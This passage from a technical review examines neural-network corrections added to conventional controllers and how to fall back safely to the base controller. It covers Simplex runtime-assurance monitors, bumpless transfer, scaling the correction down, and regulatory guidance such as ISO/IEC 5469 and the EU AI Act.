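A correction can also cause failures in cases that the base controller would have completed alone. Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji changed the mass, inertia or length of the simulated leg in 18 ways and stopped a run if a joint passed its limit. The base controller and the corrected controller both completed 8 cases, and both failed in 1. The corrected controller completed 4 cases that the base controller failed, but failed in 5 that the base controller completed. Some of the shortened legs couldn't reach the whole path, so these numbers aren't a fair estimate of how often the correction would help. They do show that an average improvement can hide a change in which cases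 fail.

The limit on the correction is most useful to defenders when they can tighten it without losing much accuracy. In another test of the same robot, halving the network's output increased the tracking error only from 7.2 to 7.7 millimetres and kept the joints about a degree further from their limits.

Engineers can also try to reduce the number of cases that need an unexplained correction. Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji replaced the network with a modified PID controller. On a walking-like path, the error was 25.0 millimetres with the base controller alone, 15.3 with the PID correction and 7.2 with the network. The hand-designed correction achieved more than half of the network's improvement, though the researchers didn't give the two corrections equal authority or tuning effort.

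*Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) describes two improvements to a rule-based controller. It was made to prefer actions that would keep the grid stable even if a line failed, and to return the grid to its original arrangement afterwards. Its performance rose by 27%, to about the same level as a learned controller's. The learned controller's clear remaining advantage was computing its actions faster.

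## Falling back to the base controller alone

The second half of the fifth premise is that the base controller can take over when the correction goes wrong. This might hold even if the correction decides many hard cases. Setting the correction to zero restores the base controller, but a safe handover may require more. Control engineers have studied what it requires for decades, mostly in systems that switch between two controllers instead of adding their outputs.

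### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known switching design, the Simplex architecture. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the three parts of Simplex. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the plant, while a simple safe controller stands by. A monitor checks each command from the advanced controller before the plant receives it. If the command would take the plant into a state the safe controller couldn't recover from, the monitor switches to that controller.

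The group's simulated rover shows how the switching rule works. The safe controller begins by braking as hard as it can, and the distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 20 centimetres to stop when decelerating at 1.6 metres per second squared. It must stop at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle, and the group adds 1 centimetre for gaps between the sensors. At top speed, the safe controller can therefore recover only if the nearest obstacle is at least 41 centimetres away. At half that speed, 26 centimetres is enough. The states that satisfy this condition make up the recoverable region. Ten times a second, the monitor simulates the network's next command and brakes if the rover would leave the region.

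In a Simplex system, one controller commands the plant at a time, whereas both parts of a residual controller always contribute to the command. Switching makes the log easier to read, because each command comes from one known source. It also simplifies proofs, because nothing is added to the safe controller's commands once it takes over, so a proof about that controller applies in full. The network can use the actuator's whole range, because the monitor limits which states the plant can reach, while a clip limits only how far the network can move the command.

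Engineers can combine the two designs by treating the base controller plus the correction as the advanced controller and the base controller alone as the safe one. But a base controller isn't necessarily safe. The rover's safe controller only stops and turns away, while a base controller carries on with the task. If the correction failed on the robot that inserts a block between two others, the hand-designed controller would keep moving the block towards obstacles it can't sense.

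Switching to a fallback controller has saved lives in service. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the pilot was the "advanced controller", and the fallback was a single fixed manoeuvre that pilots already knew from training, which helped them trust it. Its designers also blocked it from activating if a subsystem it relied on had failed, whereas the original MCAS acted on readings from a single faulty sensor.

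Researchers still recommend the architecture for much larger models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the layer that protects vehicles and robots while they are running.

### Checking plans instead of proving a controller

The original Simplex design needs a safe controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, which is hard to do for nonlinear plants. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced this proof with a check at every step:

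1. The advanced controller outputs one command.
2. A backup controller builds a plan that begins with this command and is meant to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as aircraft flying away from each other.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and sends its first command to the plant.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the last plan that passed.

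The system always stores a checked plan, so the plant stays safe even if both controllers output bad commands. The proof assumes that the system starts with a safe plan and that the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. The monitor therefore needs an accurate model of the plant and the disturbances it may face.

The group tested the method on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew with these networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot limit for a near collision. When the monitor required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. In a test with 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. A half-foot margin would be too small for real aircraft unless the check also allowed for gusts and sensor errors. In a separate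 study of simulated robots, the group showed that the check can include such an allowance and still finish in about 2 milliseconds.

This design doesn't rely on the first premise. Engineers need to trust the model and the check, but they don't need to understand either controller. A readable base controller is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety guarantee.

### Handing control back

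In the original Simplex design, the safe controller keeps control until somebody re-enables the advanced one. Phan and colleagues wanted their advanced controller, a neural network, to resume automatically, preferably without repeating its mistake. While the safe controller runs the plant, their software keeps computing the commands the network would have issued, simulates the results and penalises commands that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region.

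The safe controller took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs, and the network trained during those periods. The group then tested the network without a safe controller from 1,000 starting points. After this retraining, the number of runs in which the network output an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

The group also simulated an insulin pump, for which the safe controller can only stop delivery, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. They deliberately gave the network too little training. The safe controller had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

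The safety guarantee covers every version of the network if the monitor has the plant's true state and an accurate model. But the network that resumes control has changed since engineers tested it, so what they learned about its behaviour may be out of date.

Switching the learned residual back on too soon can also cause instability, because alternating too quickly between two controllers can produce an unstable oscillation even when each is stable on its own. Designers therefore make the condition for restoring the residual stricter than the condition for removing it.

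In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested this fallback on a physical pendulum that a small neural network balanced upright. Their monitor combines the pendulum's angles and speeds into an instability index. When the index is below 1, the pendulum is in a state from which a conventional controller is estimated to be able to recover. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, the conventional controller took over and restored its balance, and the network then resumed. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a waiting time instead for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path.

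| System | Safe controller takes over when | Network resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, rover at top speed | An obstacle would be nearer than 0.41 m | The nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away |
| Nesti and colleagues, pendulum | The index reaches 1 | The index falls below 0.1 |
| Jäger and colleagues, delivery robot | The robot's distance from the path and its angle to it leave the tested region | The robot is back in the region and at least 12.45 seconds have passed |

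The pendulum's index grows with the square of the deviation, so an index of 0.1 means the pendulum is about a third of the way from balance to the edge of the region.

### When the plant is beyond recovery

Setting the correction to zero restores the base controller, but it doesn't return the plant to a state that controller can handle. Engineers therefore have to know the region from which the base controller can recover, and switch before the plant leaves it. Both steps involve estimates. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a strict guarantee requires checking the predicted next state, because a single bad command could move their pendulum out of the region. They checked only the present state, partly to save computing time and partly because their estimate of the region was cautious.

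Jäger and colleagues estimated their region from more than a million simulations of a conventional steering controller, which they limited to 0.5 metres per second, half the robot's top speed. From any starting state in the region, the controller kept the robot within 0.681 metres of the path. The group then tested the complete system in a more detailed simulator, on a track with sharp corners. The robot strayed up to 0.708 metres with a well-trained network and up to 0.936 metres with a deliberately undertrained one. Both figures are within the 1-metre limit but above what the analysis predicted, which the group attributes to corners that the analysis hadn't covered. The analysis also assumed that the controller could set the speed directly, so a robot arriving at 1 metre per second slowed to 0.5 instantly, which a real robot can't do.

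Without the monitor, the same networks strayed 1.375 and 2.753 metres, so the switching helped. But the system with the well-trained network averaged 0.492 metres per second on this track, compared with 0.490 for the conventional controller alone, so the robot gained almost nothing from the network.

A successful correction can make the fallback less safe. A vehicle going twice as fast needs four times the distance to brake to a stop. In *Residual MPC*, the correction raises a walking robot's top speed. If an operator switched it off at that speed, the base controller would have to control a robot moving faster than it can manage.

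Falling back to the base controller can also fail when an arm is holding a load. Suppose the base controller can command at most 80 newton-metres at a joint and the correction can add 10. The arm can then hold a load that needs 88 newton-metres. If the correction is set to zero, the arm drops the load, even though the base controller is working as designed.

Engineers can keep the fallback from failing this way by always keeping the plant inside the base controller's recoverable region, but they give up any speed or load that only the correction makes possible. Jäger and colleagues likewise conclude that the performance gain in Simplex has to stay within what the safe controller can handle. A correction can still save energy or improve accuracy inside the recoverable region.

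### Removing the correction without a jump

The base controller's internal state also has to account for the missing correction. In the heating example, switching off a steady 5-point correction would drop the valve from 50% to 45% until the integral term rose to compensate.

The remedy is to add 5 points to the integral term when the correction disappears. The PI controller then outputs 50%, and the valve doesn't move. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The form of PID that Bloor and colleagues used in their reactor can do this automatically because it computes only the change from the previous command. For this to work, the software must store the total command of 50% as the previous command, not the base controller's 45%.

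Copying the latest correction into the integral term isn't always right:

- The correction may be temporary. If the network usually adds 1 point but is adding 5 because somebody has opened a door, transferring all 5 will overheat the room after the door closes.
- The valve may be saturated. With a base command of 98% and a correction of 5 points, the valve is at 100%, so the software should transfer only 2 points. If it transfers 5, the PI controller's output rises to 103%, and the valve stays fully open for longer than it should.
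- The network may be faulty. If corrupted weights have changed its output from −5 to +5, copying the +5 preserves the error that the operator wanted to remove.

Software can instead reduce the correction slowly, for instance by a point a minute, so that the integral term has time to compensate. This works for heating a room but is too slow for a falling robot. It also fails if the base controller has no integral action. For example, a schedule based only on outdoor temperature would leave the room colder for as long as the correction stayed off.

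### A base controller that nobody has run alone

The base controller also has to suit the plant's current condition. A learned correction can keep a room comfortable for months while the valve weakens and the base controller's settings go out of date. Switching off the correction would then expose the whole fault at once, unless an alarm on the correction's size had already led a technician to inspect the valve and retune the base controller.

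A proof about the fallback can also become outdated as the plant wears. Hobbs and colleagues note that Simplex lets engineers change the advanced controller without verifying the fallback again, which is one of its main attractions. But they warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. Nesti and colleagues checked their pendulum's recoverable region by varying the model's parameters by 5% and found no state that they had wrongly classed as recoverable, but wear can change a plant by much more than that.

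The base controller may also have changed. Training a PID controller together with a network, as in Félix-Arredondo and colleagues' simulations, changes the PID settings, so a test of the original controller wouldn't apply to the new one. After Liu and colleagues' second round of correction, switching off the last network still leaves the first one running.

Engineers can't tell from logs recorded with the correction on how the base controller would behave alone, so they have to run it alone, preferably in both easy and demanding conditions. For a heating system, a technician could switch the correction off for a few hours on a mild day and again on a cold one. A similar test on an aircraft near its limits would be dangerous, so engineers would have to rely on a simulator for the cases that matter most.

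### Turning the correction down

Abrupt switching can wear out actuators and unsettle passengers, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest blending the two controllers' commands as the plant nears the edge of the safe region. For a residual controller, this means multiplying the correction by a factor s between 0 and 1:

command = base + s × clipped correction

If s reaches zero before the plant reaches the edge of the recoverable region, the base controller is already acting alone when its full authority is needed. The limit that Kim and colleagues derived for their robot arm instead allows larger corrections as the error grows. A designer can combine the two rules by letting the correction grow with moderate errors and then shrink to zero well before the edge.

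*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* also raises the correction's authority when performance drops and lowers it as performance recovers. Leaving out a minimum value and a small constant, its rule is

authority ∝ (normal score − present score) / (normal score − worst score since the drop)

The fraction is about 1 when the score is lowest, whether the drop was mild or severe, and it falls to zero as the score returns to normal. The controller also weakens any part of the correction that opposes the learned base policy. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot became 15% heavier. It took 168 steps to regain half of its lost performance with this rule and 3,367 without it. The base policy alone took 1,950 steps, so the correction slowed recovery when it could freely oppose the base policy.

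The rule assumes that the base policy still acts in roughly the right direction after the change. When an actuator fault was severe enough to make the base policy fail, the robot also failed with the correction added.

The correction can also be reduced according to uncertainty. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) measured the uncertainty of the base policy, which in their experiments was also a trained network. The base policy acts alone when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and the correction is added when it is above. This helps training by focusing exploration on situations where the base policy needs correcting. They lowered the threshold to zero during training, so by the end the correction always acted. When they kept the threshold constant, the robot couldn't improve much on the base policy.

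The method assumes that confidence is a sign of correctness. In two simulated kitchen tasks, the base policy had learned from demonstrations that included a lot of aimless activity. When uncertainty was measured as the distance from the current situation to the nearest training example, the correction did not improve on the base policy. A familiar situation was no evidence that the base policy would act correctly. Measuring disagreement among several trained base policies worked better.

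A fallback for a conventional base controller would more likely depend on an estimate of the network's uncertainty. Suppose the software reduces a 5-point heating correction to 1 point when the weather is unlike anything in the training data. If the uncertainty estimate is too low in unfamiliar weather, the full 5 points reach the valve. The fixed clip still limits the correction, which is a good reason to keep it even when the software also scales the correction. If the estimate is too high in familiar weather, the room loses 4 points of correction that it may need.

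Correctly estimating that a situation is unfamiliar can also lead to the wrong action. The uneven ground in *Residual MPC* was unfamiliar to the network, but reducing the correction there would have made the robot fall. The software has to estimate whether the base controller would do better, which is harder than estimating whether the network has seen the situation before.

### What guidance asks of learned controllers

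Functional-safety engineers usually protect equipment with a separate system that shuts it down or keeps it within limits. Standards Australia's *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024* (2024) adopts an international technical report on how AI fits into this practice. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and AI-controlled equipment that a non-AI safety function keeps safe. A Simplex system with a conventional monitor and safe controller fits the third case well. The categories depend on the AI's role, not on how far it can change a command, so a correction limited to 5% has no separate category. A clip that runs independently of the network could form part of a non-AI safety function, but engineers would still have to show that corrections within the limit are safe for the plant.

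In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment. CISA, the US agency that co-wrote it, lists models that drift over time and bypassed safety processes among the risks that operators must manage. Limiting the correction reduces the harm from drift but doesn't by itself prevent a bypass. Adding the correction before the safety checks, as *SwingRL* does, keeps a correction of any size from bypassing them.

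The European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that people can oversee the systems and, where appropriate, stop them in a safe state. The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose and has no separate category for networks that make only small corrections. Most heating systems would probably be in a safe state with the network switched off and the PI controller still running. If a robot is walking at a speed that only the correction makes possible, the operator would need a stopping procedure that keeps the correction on until the robot has slowed down.
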